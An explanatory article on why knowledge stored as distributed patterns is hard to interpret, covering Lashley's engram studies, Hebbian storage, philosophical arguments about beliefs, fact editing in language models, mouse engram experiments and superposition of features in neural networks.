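# Why knowledge stored as distributed patterns is hard to interpret, in brains and in neural networks

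## What it means for knowledge to be stored as a distributed pattern

In a distributed representation, each item of information corresponds to a pattern over many simple parts, and each part belongs to the patterns of many items. Brains hold much of their knowledge in this form, and so do artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind language models and image recognisers. In a filing cabinet or computer memory, by contrast, each record has an address, and anyone who knows the address can read or erase that record alone. A distributed store has no such addresses, so an engineer can print every number inside a language model and still not know which of them hold the name of the French capital. A neuroscientist with a perfect wiring diagram of a brain would have much the same problem. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned by examining its internals,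 and neuroscientists have been attempting the same with brains for much longer.

### Units, weights and activations

A unit is one neuron in a brain, or one artificial neuron in a network. An artificial unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight, or strength, of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A positive weight lets one unit excite another, and a negative weight lets it inhibit the other. In a brain, the nearest counterpart of an activation is a neuron's firing rate, and the nearest counterpart of a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects the next.

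A network usually starts with random weights, and a training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to them to improve the output. Nobody assigns a meaning to a unit or picks a weight by hand, so there is no record of what each unit or weight represents.

Artificial networks usually have their units arranged in layers. One layer's activations for one input form a vector, a list of *n* numbers that marks a point in *n*-dimensional space. If a layer has two units and an input produces activations of 3 and 1, the vector is the point (3, 1) on a plane. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion among the units' activations. To find how far a vector extends along a direction, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the point (3, 1) gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Reading most directions combines the activations of every unit in the layer,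 but the direction (1, 0) gives only the first unit's activation, so reading a single unit is a special case of reading a direction.

Many researchers think that networks use directions to represent features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to a text, for example to indicate whether it is a question, how positive its tone is, or whether it is about dogs. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector for a text is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value for that text.

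Current language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and the vectors at other positions, then adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts that researchers have matched to directions in the residual stream. It also points out that the stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features to represent, so the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

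Weights and activations hold knowledge in different senses. A language model translating a recipe still knows who wrote *Hamlet*, in that it would give the answer if asked, but none of its activations need represent Shakespeare at that moment. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) write in their book chapter *Distributed Representations* that patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere". The network keeps only the connection strengths that let it re-create them. Each connection helps to re-create many patterns, so no pattern is stored in a separate place.

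An investigator can study a network's activations or its weights. Activations come with a known input, which helps in interpreting them, but a recording shows only the knowledge that input happened to activate. The weights contain everything the network has learned, but without an accompanying input to help interpret them.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Suppose a layer of 20 units, each on or off, represents one thing at a time. In a local code, each unit stands for a different thing, so the layer can represent 20 things. In a sparse code, a few units are on together. If exactly three are on at a time, the layer can represent 1,140 things. In a fully distributed code, any combination of units can be on, so the layer can represent 2²⁰ things, or a little over a million.

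A distributed code can represent more things than a local code with the same number of units, but it is worse at representing several at once. In a local code, each thing has its own unit, so several can be active together without confusion. When two patterns in a fully distributed code occur together, they combine into a third pattern, which may well have a meaning of its own. Sparse codes, which use only a few active units per pattern, cause this confusion less often, but they have fewer patterns available than fully distributed codes.

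Hinton and colleagues showed that a distributed code can record a dot's position more accurately when each unit responds to a larger area. Suppose each unit responds whenever the dot falls inside that unit's circular zone. As the dot moves along a line, the set of active units changes only when the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and larger zones put more edges in its way. For *n* zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), so in six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The code is then hard to understand by studying units one by one, because each unit gives only a rough indication of where the dot is and the precision comes from the combination. If many dots are crowded together, however, large zones blur them into one another. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be about as wide as the spacing between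 the dots.

Distributed codes also generalise automatically. In the chapter's example, someone learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it more likely that gorillas do. If similar patterns represent the two animals, changing the weights leading out of the chimpanzee pattern also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern. If the person then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further weight changes detach the fact from the part of the pattern that all apes share and leave it attached to the part specific to chimpanzees. In a local code, the chimpanzee and gorilla units have separate connections, so a designer must add another process to generalise from one to the other. Automatic transfer causes errors when the items are unrelated.

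Distributed storage also affects what happens when a network is damaged. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to produce the "meanings" of 20 three-letter words, where each meaning was a random pattern over 30 output units. The letters were connected to the meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit made several words slightly less reliable but did not erase any word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of another word. They compare this with patients who, after certain brain injuries, look at the word "peach" and say "apricot".

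In a second test, they added noise to every connection of the intermediate units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network. It improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy during its original training. Words left out of the retraining also recovered, even though words and meanings were paired at random, so practice on one word gave no information about another. This happened because every weight contributed to every word, so retraining on some words also repaired the weights for the others.

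Distributed codes are harder to interpret than local ones. The chapter describes a local unit as a "handle" that a theorist can name and use to tell what part of the network stands for. The chapter also questions how useful such handles are. People who wire up a network by hand feel that they understand it, but that feeling can be an illusion if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of influences among its units.

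### Where the idea came from

From the 1910s onwards, the American psychologist Karl Lashley looked for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain, by training rats and then cutting away parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, the results he published in 1929 covered mazes of three levels of difficulty and six degrees of injury. Rats with larger injuries made more errors, especially in the hard mazes, but the location of the injury made little difference. Lashley called the effect of injury size "mass action" and the apparent ability of any intact part to do the work of a missing one "equipotentiality".

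Rats trained to distinguish white shapes on a black background did just as well when the brightness was reversed or the solid shapes were replaced with outlines, even though the light then fell on quite different cells of the retina. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) concluded that a habit cannot depend on a fixed set of cells. He compared the brain to an electric sign, where letters move across a bank of lamps and no lamp belongs to a particular letter.

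The maze results are weaker evidence for distributed storage than they look. Lashley himself saw that they could mean either that a habit has no specialised cells or that its specialised cells are scattered evenly through the cortex. Later critics developed the second explanation. A rat in a maze uses touch, smell and hearing as well as sight, as W. W. Norton notes, so one maze habit may consist of many separate local connections, and a larger injury would destroy more of them. Alternatively, the brain may keep several copies of each memory. In either case, performance would decline gradually with the size of the injury even without a distributed code. The recovery of unpractised words in the 1986 network is a better test, because separate units or separate copies for each word would not produce it.

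In 1950 Lashley summed up 33 years of this work. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) gives his two conclusions: memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, and a memory trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. How such a trace could work he did not know. The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* quotes his remark that he sometimes felt forced to conclude that "learning is just not possible", to which he added that it does nevertheless sometimes occur. (Neuroscientists have since found small groups of cells in mice, called engram cells, whose activation brings back a particular memory.)

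Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who spent five years in the 1940s at the laboratory that Lashley directed, proposed a mechanism in a 1949 book. When one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, he suggested, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. Cells that are often active together would then form a "cell assembly", a group that keeps itself firing for a short time after the stimulus has gone. Hebb's theory therefore had two kinds of memory trace, a temporary one in the circulating activity and a lasting one in the connections. These correspond to the activations and weights of an artificial neural network. Hebb asked Lashley to write the book with him, but Lashley declined, having written in 1930 that there was no evidence that synapses change with use.

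Hinton and colleagues turned these proposals into networks that ran on computers, and they narrowed Lashley's claim. Different kinds of knowledge, such as knowledge of mental images and sentence structure, would still need separate modules, with distributed patterns inside each module. Distributed storage is therefore compatible with the long medical record of injuries to one part of the brain that destroy a particular ability.

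### Two memories in four units

A store small enough to check by hand shows why such knowledge is hard to read. Take four units, each connected to every unit including itself, and two patterns of activation to remember:

a = (1, 1, −1, −1)  
b = (1, −1, 1, −1)

A simple numerical version of Hebb's rule makes the weight between two units equal to the product of their activations. Units with the same sign get a connection of +1, and units with opposite signs get −1. For the pattern a, this gives a four-by-four table of weights, written aa′, where a′ (the transpose of a) is the same list of numbers turned from a column into a row. To store both memories in the same connections, one adds the two tables:

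```
                   [  2   0   0  −2 ]
W = aa′ + bb′  =   [  0   2  −2   0 ]
                   [  0  −2   2   0 ]
                   [ −2   0   0   2 ]
```

To recall a memory, we present it to the network, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs. For a, the first unit receives 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 4. The other three receive 4, −4 and −4. The output is Wa = 4a, the stored pattern at four times the strength. Likewise, Wb = 4b. The memories do not interfere with each other because a and b are at right angles, which means the products of their matching entries add up to zero.

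The store has some of the advantages that Hinton and colleagues described. An incomplete cue, (1, 1, −1, 0), produces the output (2, 4, −4, −2), which matches the signs of a in all four positions. If the connection from unit 4 to unit 1 is cut, the store returns a as (2, 4, −4, −4) and b as (2, −4, 4, −4). Both memories are a little weaker in the first position, but neither is lost.

Half the weights in W are zero, including the one between units 1 and 2, even though both memories contribute to that connection. The two units have the same sign in a, which adds 1 to the weight, and opposite signs in b, which subtracts 1. If the network stored only a, the weight would be 1. Because the two contributions cancel, the weight looks the same as it would for a connection that neither memory had affected, and someone who inspected the network might reasonably conclude that the two units are unrelated.

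A worse difficulty appears when one tries to work backwards from W to the memories. Consider a different pair:

c = (√2, 0, 0, −√2)  
d = (0, √2, −√2, 0)

The table cc′ has 2, −2, −2 and 2 in its four corners and zeros elsewhere. The table dd′ has 2, −2, −2 and 2 in its central block and zeros elsewhere. Their sum is exactly W, so a network that had learned c and d instead of a and b would have the same weights as this one.

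The patterns c and d also produce W because they are blends of the original memories, with c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2. For any angle *t*, the patterns cos *t* × a + sin *t* × b and −sin *t* × a + cos *t* × b produce W as well, so infinitely many pairs of memories fit the weights equally well. Testing the network's behaviour does not show which pair it learned either, because it multiplies c, d and every other blend of a and b by 4, just as it does a and b themselves.

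We can work out the memories from W if we also know that the stored patterns contain only +1 and −1. Each diagonal entry of W is then a sum of 1s, one for each memory, so the 2s there show that W stores two memories. The entry for units 1 and 4 is −2, so their product is −1 in both memories, which means they have opposite signs in each. The same holds for units 2 and 3. The entry for units 1 and 2 is 0, so they agree in one memory and disagree in the other. Only a and b fit all these entries, though W doesn't determine their order or whether all the signs in either one are reversed, since −a gives the same products as a.

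If the investigator did not know this rule, they might plausibly assume instead that each memory uses as few units as possible. Of all the pairs that fit, c and d would then be the best, because they have two active units each, while a and b have four each. The investigator would report one memory in units 1 and 4 and another in units 2 and 3, and would be wrong about both even though the report accounted for every weight.

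The same freedom exists on a much larger scale in current research tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns the activations of the network under study into a code with few active entries, then rebuilds the activations from that code using a large learned dictionary. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that one can mix the entries of the code and undo the mixing in the dictionary without changing the reconstruction. A penalty that favours sparse codes narrows the choice until only the order and signs of the entries are free, as they are under the rule of +1 and −1 in the four-unit store. An accurate reconstruction therefore cannot by itself show that the dictionary matches what the network has learned. Reading a distributed store requires an assumption about its code, and the evidence for that assumption has to come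 from something other than the accuracy of the reconstruction.

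## Whether a single fact or memory can be located

When one connection contributes to many memories, it is unclear what it would mean to find where a network or a brain stores any one of them. In 1990 three philosophers argued that no such place would exist, and that if human memory works this way, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. Researchers can now test parts of that argument by altering what looks like a single fact in a language model, or activating what looks like a single memory in a mouse, and seeing what else changes.

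### The argument against beliefs

Everyday psychology explains what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, call its central assumption propositional modularity: a belief is a separate state, it has a meaning, and it can cause actions and further beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator and having forgotten nothing else. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train, Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying. Everyday psychology assumes that he used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and that there is a fact about which. The argument then runs as follows:

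1. Everyday psychology is committed to beliefs that are separate, meaningful and individually able to cause things.
2. In a network with distributed storage, no separate part represents any one proposition.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask which of the stored propositions caused a particular output.
4. If human memory is a network of this kind, nothing in it matches the beliefs of everyday psychology, and there are no such beliefs.

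The conclusion holds only if human memory is such a network, and Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether it is. They pointed out that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist could use the same argument in reverse, against distributed models of memory. The last step, from a mistaken theory of beliefs to the claim that beliefs don't exist, also needs an extra judgement. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but the planets exist, whereas phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs would turn out to be like phlogiston, though they admitted that no general rule separates the two kinds of case. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich later suspected that the claim that beliefs don't exist is neither true nor false, because no theory of reference settles what a word like "belief" refers to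 when the theory behind it is badly mistaken.

To illustrate the second step, they built two small networks. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. Each proposition was encoded as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

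Network B was trained on the same sixteen propositions as Network A, plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a memory model made of labelled nodes and links, a researcher could add this proposition as one new node with its links, and could delete it without changing anything else. Network B's weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no group of differences corresponded to fish having eggs. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it was senseless to ask whether the new proposition had played a part in a given output. They also concluded that the many possible networks that encode "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a network theorist could describe, so a psychology built on such networks could have no laws about people who believe that dogs have fur.

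The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would also differ throughout, so the differences between A and B may have nothing to do with fish eggs. Swapping the four hidden units, along with their connections, would also rearrange the weights without changing the output. An investigator can also look at every weight and still not recognise the memories in them, as the four-unit store showed. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their networks might contain a hidden system of separate storage and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it.

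### Where the separate beliefs might be

Some critics located beliefs in the network's activations. Each proposition produces its own pattern over the four hidden units of Network A (for "Dogs have fur", activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12 per cent). But a pattern lasts only as long as its input, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it. Other critics therefore identified a belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues replied that this gives beliefs the right duration but does not separate them. The same weights underlie all of the dispositions, so nothing makes it true that Clouseau's disposition about the train was active and his disposition about the hotel was not.

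Andy Clark proposed a test that does not require a separate part for each belief. As Stich describes it, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that people often have another reason that would have led them to the same result. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train to reach a conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and concluded the same thing, so Clark's test would wrongly rule out the belief about the train as a cause. The objection also applies to experiments on brains and networks. If removing a part changes nothing, the part may have been inactive, or something else may have taken over its function.

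Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, criticized the move from the second step to the third. A representation spread over many units can still cause things, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument that it can't. A single cause at one level of description also doesn't have to be a single item at the level below. Egan's example is the gene for sickle-cell disease, which geneticists treat as one cause whether or not biochemists treat it as a unit too. The example is weak, since biochemists had traced the disease to one changed amino acid in haemoglobin by the 1950s, but the general point does not depend on it. Egan also doubts that people can gain or lose exactly one belief. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him.

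Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, took the argument to assume that when the units and connections behind one representation are active, every other representation that uses them must be active too. As a counterexample, they described a network where this does not happen. Egan adds that a single distributed representation can be inserted into or deleted from their network. Ramsey replied that the parts of the network that act separately are not truly distributed.

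Paul Smolensky defended the possibility of psychological laws about belief in a chapter subtitled *A case for belief*. Networks that encode the same proposition can share structure, as a simple case shows. In a network without hidden units, the answer depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, so the weight settings that produce "true" for "Dogs have fur" are exactly those on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. Hidden units bend the boundary, but there is evidence that larger networks share structure too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Laakso and Cottrell (2000) found strongly similar activation patterns in networks of different structures that had learned the same task. It also describes Nicholas Shea's proposal that the meaning belongs to clusters of activation patterns and the relations between them, which one can compare across networks.

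The four-unit store shows that a memory can be separable without being stored in its own location. Subtracting the table aa′ from the weights deletes memory a completely and leaves memory b at full strength, although both used every connection. The deletion is clean only because a and b are at right angles, and it requires already knowing a. Whether real networks allow anything similar is an empirical question.

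### Finding and rewriting a fact in a language model

Activity at a location can be both sufficient to trigger a memory and necessary for it without the location containing the memory, though these three claims are easily confused. Pressing a doorbell's button is enough to ring the bell, and cutting the button's wire stops visitors from ringing it, but the chime that makes the sound is elsewhere in the house.

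In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the parts of a language model that recall facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their method, causal tracing, uses three kinds of run. In the first, the model completes a sentence about the tower with "Paris", and the researchers record all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the words "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but put back one recorded activation vector, at one layer and one token position, and measure how far the probability of "Paris" recovers. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where restoring the original activity brings back the answer.

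According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), the map showed that recall depended disproportionately on a few feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. A feed-forward block is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately, using two sets of weights. Meng and colleagues interpreted it as a key-value memory, in which the first set of weights turns the subject's vector into a key, *k*. The second set, *W*, turns the key into a value, *Wk*, which carries information about the subject and goes into the residual stream.

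If that is right, one can change a fact by changing the value that its key retrieves. To make *k* retrieve a new value *v*, the simplest change to the weights is

*W*(new) = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*′ / (*k* · *k*)

where *k* · *k* is the sum of the squares of the key's entries. When the new weights act on *k*, the added part contributes exactly *v* − *Wk*, so the output is *v*. The added table has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, as in the tables aa′ and bb′ that made up the four-unit store. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, is a refinement of this formula that takes account of which keys are common.

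The formula also shows how an edit affects other facts. For another key *q*, the output changes by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by (*k* · *q*)/(*k* · *k*). If the keys are at right angles, nothing changes. If *k* is (1, 1, 0, 0) and *q* is (1, 0, 1, 0), half of the edit carries over to *q*. For two facts about the same person, all of it carries over. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, and in a model that reads from left to right, activations there cannot depend on later words. "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie worked at" therefore have the same key. The new value has to be one that later layers use for the birthplace and ignore for the employer.

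*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing results did not indicate which layer to edit. Edits often succeeded at layers where, according to tracing, the fact was not stored. A plausible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a researcher can insert a new value at many points before the model produces its answer. Tracing was still useful for choosing a token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. But the paper concludes that tracing and editing test different things, so a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was in the edited weights. Tracing finds activity that is sufficient to restore an answer, and editing finds weights that can be changed to replace it, but neither method shows which weights contain the original fact.

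Common practice in 2026 still follows the 2022 account. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that mainstream methods alter the second set of weights in early feed-forward blocks. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and found that their recall also depends on the early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. The location is therefore not just a product of reading from left to right. The finding is stronger evidence about the route models use to recall facts than about where they store them.

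Researchers usually judge an edit by whether it works on the original prompt, carries over to paraphrases and leaves unrelated answers alone. Harder tests have exposed failures. *ALOE* (2026) lists edits that disturb other facts about the same subject, damage knowledge well outside their intended scope, or fail to change facts implied by the new one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, QAEdit, in which edits that worked on their own prompts did worse when the questions were natural, when the model could answer at length, and when researchers made many edits in a row. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that repeated editing often makes models forget other things.

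Some of this damage follows from the arithmetic. ROME changes one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT can insert thousands at once, but according to the reproducibility study, neither has an explicit mechanism for protecting other facts in the same weights. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts each change to directions at right angles to the keys of facts that should stay the same, which makes *k* · *q* zero for them. But the space of keys has a limited number of dimensions, and once the protected keys point in enough independent directions to fill it, no direction remains for a new edit, so the protection can only be approximate.

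These results count against the strongest form of the 1990 argument. Engineers can change one answer in a network with distributed storage and leave most others intact, which is close to what Ramsey and colleagues thought only a model with separate parts would allow. The separation is incomplete, though, and its failures are hard to interpret. If an edit changes the network's answer about the tower's city to Rome but doesn't change its answer about the country to Italy, it may have altered a form of words rather than anything like a belief. But people don't always follow through on the consequences of their beliefs either. Ramsey and colleagues observed that a person who learns that the keys are in the refrigerator may keep looking for them in the bedroom.

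### Switching on a memory in a mouse

Neuroscientists look for engram cells, the cells behind a particular memory, by marking those that were active when an animal learned something. A neuron that has just been very active switches on certain genes, including *c-fos*. Researchers breed or infect mice so that the same genetic switch also makes the cell produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food blocks production of this protein. The researchers withdraw the drug shortly before the learning session and restore it afterwards, so that mainly cells active in that period make the protein. Days later, light from an optical fibre can make those cells fire.

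In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues used this method in the hippocampus, a region important for memories of places and events. They gave mice electric shocks in one chamber and then moved them to another, where the mice showed little fear. When light reactivated the marked cells, the mice froze, which is a sign of fear. Mice whose marked cells came from an experience without shocks did not respond this way. A year later the same group marked the cells that were active in a harmless chamber and reactivated them while the mice received shocks somewhere else. Afterwards the mice froze in the harmless chamber.

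Both experiments show that activity in a small group of cells can trigger a learned fear, and the second shows that the cells are specific enough that activating them can substitute for being in a particular place. However, freezing shows only that the mouse is afraid, not whether it is recalling the chamber in any detail. Light also makes the marked cells fire together, without the timing they would have in natural recall.

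Researchers test whether particular cells are necessary for a memory by destroying or silencing them. In 2009 Jin-Hee Han and colleagues killed neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, that were especially likely to have taken part in learning. The mice lost their learned fear, while mice that lost a similar number of other neurons kept it. This loss was much more selective than any Lashley's injuries produced. But destroying part of a pathway can also block access to a memory stored elsewhere, and a memory may survive the loss of the cells that normally carry it if other cells can take over.

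A single memory is also spread across several brain regions. Dheeraj Roy and colleagues (2022) examined 247 brain regions in mice that had learned to fear a chamber, and identified 117 that were likely to hold engram cells for that memory. Reactivating cells in several regions together produced stronger recall than reactivating cells in just one. A small group of cells in the hippocampus can therefore be enough to start recall, while much of what the animal recalls depends on cells in other regions.

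An experiment by Tomás Ryan and colleagues in 2015 makes it even harder to say that particular cells "contain" a memory. Just after training, they gave mice a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which cells need to strengthen synapses long-term. The next day the mice did not freeze in the chamber, and their engram cells lacked the strengthened synapses found in untreated mice. Activating those cells with light still made the mice freeze. Ryan and colleagues inferred that the memory had survived in the pattern of connections between engram cells, and that natural cues could reach it only if the synapses had been strengthened. In a doctoral thesis, O'Sullivan (2024) starts from the problem that "we remember, and yet no memory has ever been found", and asks whether the experiments or the concepts are to blame.

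Mace argues in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that the difficulty is partly conceptual. Neuroscientists usually test whether a pattern of activity accompanies a memory, whether blocking it impairs the behaviour and whether recreating it brings the behaviour about. These tests do not determine whether the memory is carried by a group of neurons, a set of synapses or molecules inside the cells, because intervening on one usually changes the others. For example, light that activates a cell also drives its synapses and the chemistry inside it. The boundaries of an engram are also uncertain. If two researchers' groups of engram cells differ by a few neurons, there is not yet a way to tell whether they have identified the same engram with different accuracy or two different things, and where the group ends often depends on the sensitivity of the marking method. Mace suggests taking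 a pragmatic view of claims about what carries a memory, instead of assuming that the brain has natural units to discover.

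## How a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons

Editing one fact leaves another unchanged when their keys are at right angles, but a layer of *n* units has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. A language model has far more concepts than that, so their directions would have to overlap, and reading one concept would pick up traces of others. According to the superposition hypothesis, training produces this overlap because the resulting errors hurt the model's performance less than leaving concepts out would.

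If a layer represents *m* features, its activation vector is

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*w*ₘ

where *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* for the current input and *w*ᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The simplest way to read feature *i* is to measure how far *h* extends along *w*ᵢ:

*w*ᵢ · *h* = *f*ᵢ + the sum of *f*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) over all other features *j*

The first term is the true value, and the rest is interference. Another feature adds to the interference only if it is active and its direction is not at right angles to *w*ᵢ.

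### Five features in two dimensions

In a layer with two units and five features, the feature directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The overlap *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ is then the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two steps apart. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its own reading is correct, but its two neighbours each give a false reading of 0.31.

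A threshold removes the false readings. The network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, which an artificial unit can do in one step. The cost is that the true reading shrinks from 1 to 0.69. With two active features, the result depends on which two they are:

| Active features | Readings of features 1 to 5 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
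| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, features 1 and 3, the neighbours of feature 2, are both active. The threshold removes them both and leaves a false signal for feature 2. Features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation vector as feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62, so a better way of reading the layer would not help.

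This code is useful only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more of the five are active together on only about 0.1% of inputs. A layer that gave two features a unit each and ignored the other three would miss an active feature on about 3% of inputs. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active on 81% of inputs, and the shared code would be wrong too often to be useful. Most concepts are rare. For example, few sentences mention any particular person, city or disease.

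### Small networks that learn to share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks learn such codes through training. Each input was a list of made-up feature values, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list *f* into a smaller number of hidden units, *h* = *Wf*, where the columns of *W* are the feature directions. It then tried to rebuild the list as ReLU(*W*′*h* + *b*). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a learned offset for each feature, which acts as a threshold when negative. Training reduced the squared error of the rebuilt list, with errors on some features weighted more heavily than others.

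With five features and two hidden units, the network represented more features when they were sparser. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon like the one above.

A version without the ReLU never shared dimensions. Its training in effect balances two kinds of error. Leaving out feature *i* adds error proportional to (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)², and each overlap between two features adds error proportional to (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)². In a purely linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the total. The ReLU changes the error from overlaps. When one feature is active on its own, a negative overlap adds no error, because the ReLU replaces the resulting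 negative reading with zero. A small positive overlap adds none either if the offset pushes the reading below zero. Opposite pairs have only negative overlaps, which is why they appear before the pentagon as sparsity increases.

In a larger run with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the features formed small groups, including opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these regular shapes were partly due to their set-up, and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research since then, reports that other training objectives produce other shapes, and that features that often occur together can form clusters and rings. The effect of sparsity is more general. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that the width a toy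 network needs to represent every feature grows with the average number of features active at once.

### Reading the features back

The number of features a layer can hold depends on the readout, the procedure that recovers the feature values from *h*. Shi and colleagues show this with two features in one dimension. Each is on with probability *p*, and their directions are opposite, so the single activation is *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A rectified readout gives feature 1 the value *h* when *h* is positive and feature 2 the value −*h* when *h* is negative. It fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and *h* is zero. It recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, which is 89% when *p* is 0.1 and 99% when *p* is 0.01.

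A linear readout can only multiply *h* by a number and add a constant. Each feature contributes half the variance of *h*, and a linear readout cannot separate the two contributions, so it leaves at least 50% of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Researchers often look for a concept by training a linear probe on a layer's activations. In this example, the probe would do poorly on two features that the next layer could recover almost perfectly, so a low probe score does not show that a concept is absent.

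For larger layers, the required width depends on the number of features, *m*, and the number active at once, *k*. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear readout needs a width of roughly *k*² log *m* to work for every combination of *k* active features. Two randomly chosen directions in *n* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*n*. In the worst case, the overlaps of all the active features have the same sign and add up to about *k*/√*n*, so *n* has to grow with *k*² to keep the total below a fixed error. The factor log *m* arises because, with more features, some pairs will overlap more than is typical. Garg and colleagues also proved that choosing the directions more cleverly would hardly reduce the required width.

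A sparse readout works differently. It considers all the combinations of feature values that would produce *h* and chooses the one with the smallest total. This method comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs signals from fewer measurements than they have entries. For suitable directions, including randomly chosen ones, it recovers every combination exactly with a width of about *k* log(*m*/*k*). For a million features, and leaving out the constant factors in both formulas, the widths compare as follows:

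| Features active at once | Linear readout, *k*² log *m* | Sparse readout, *k* log(*m*/*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,400 | 115 |
| 20 | 5,500 | 216 |
| 40 | 22,100 | 405 |

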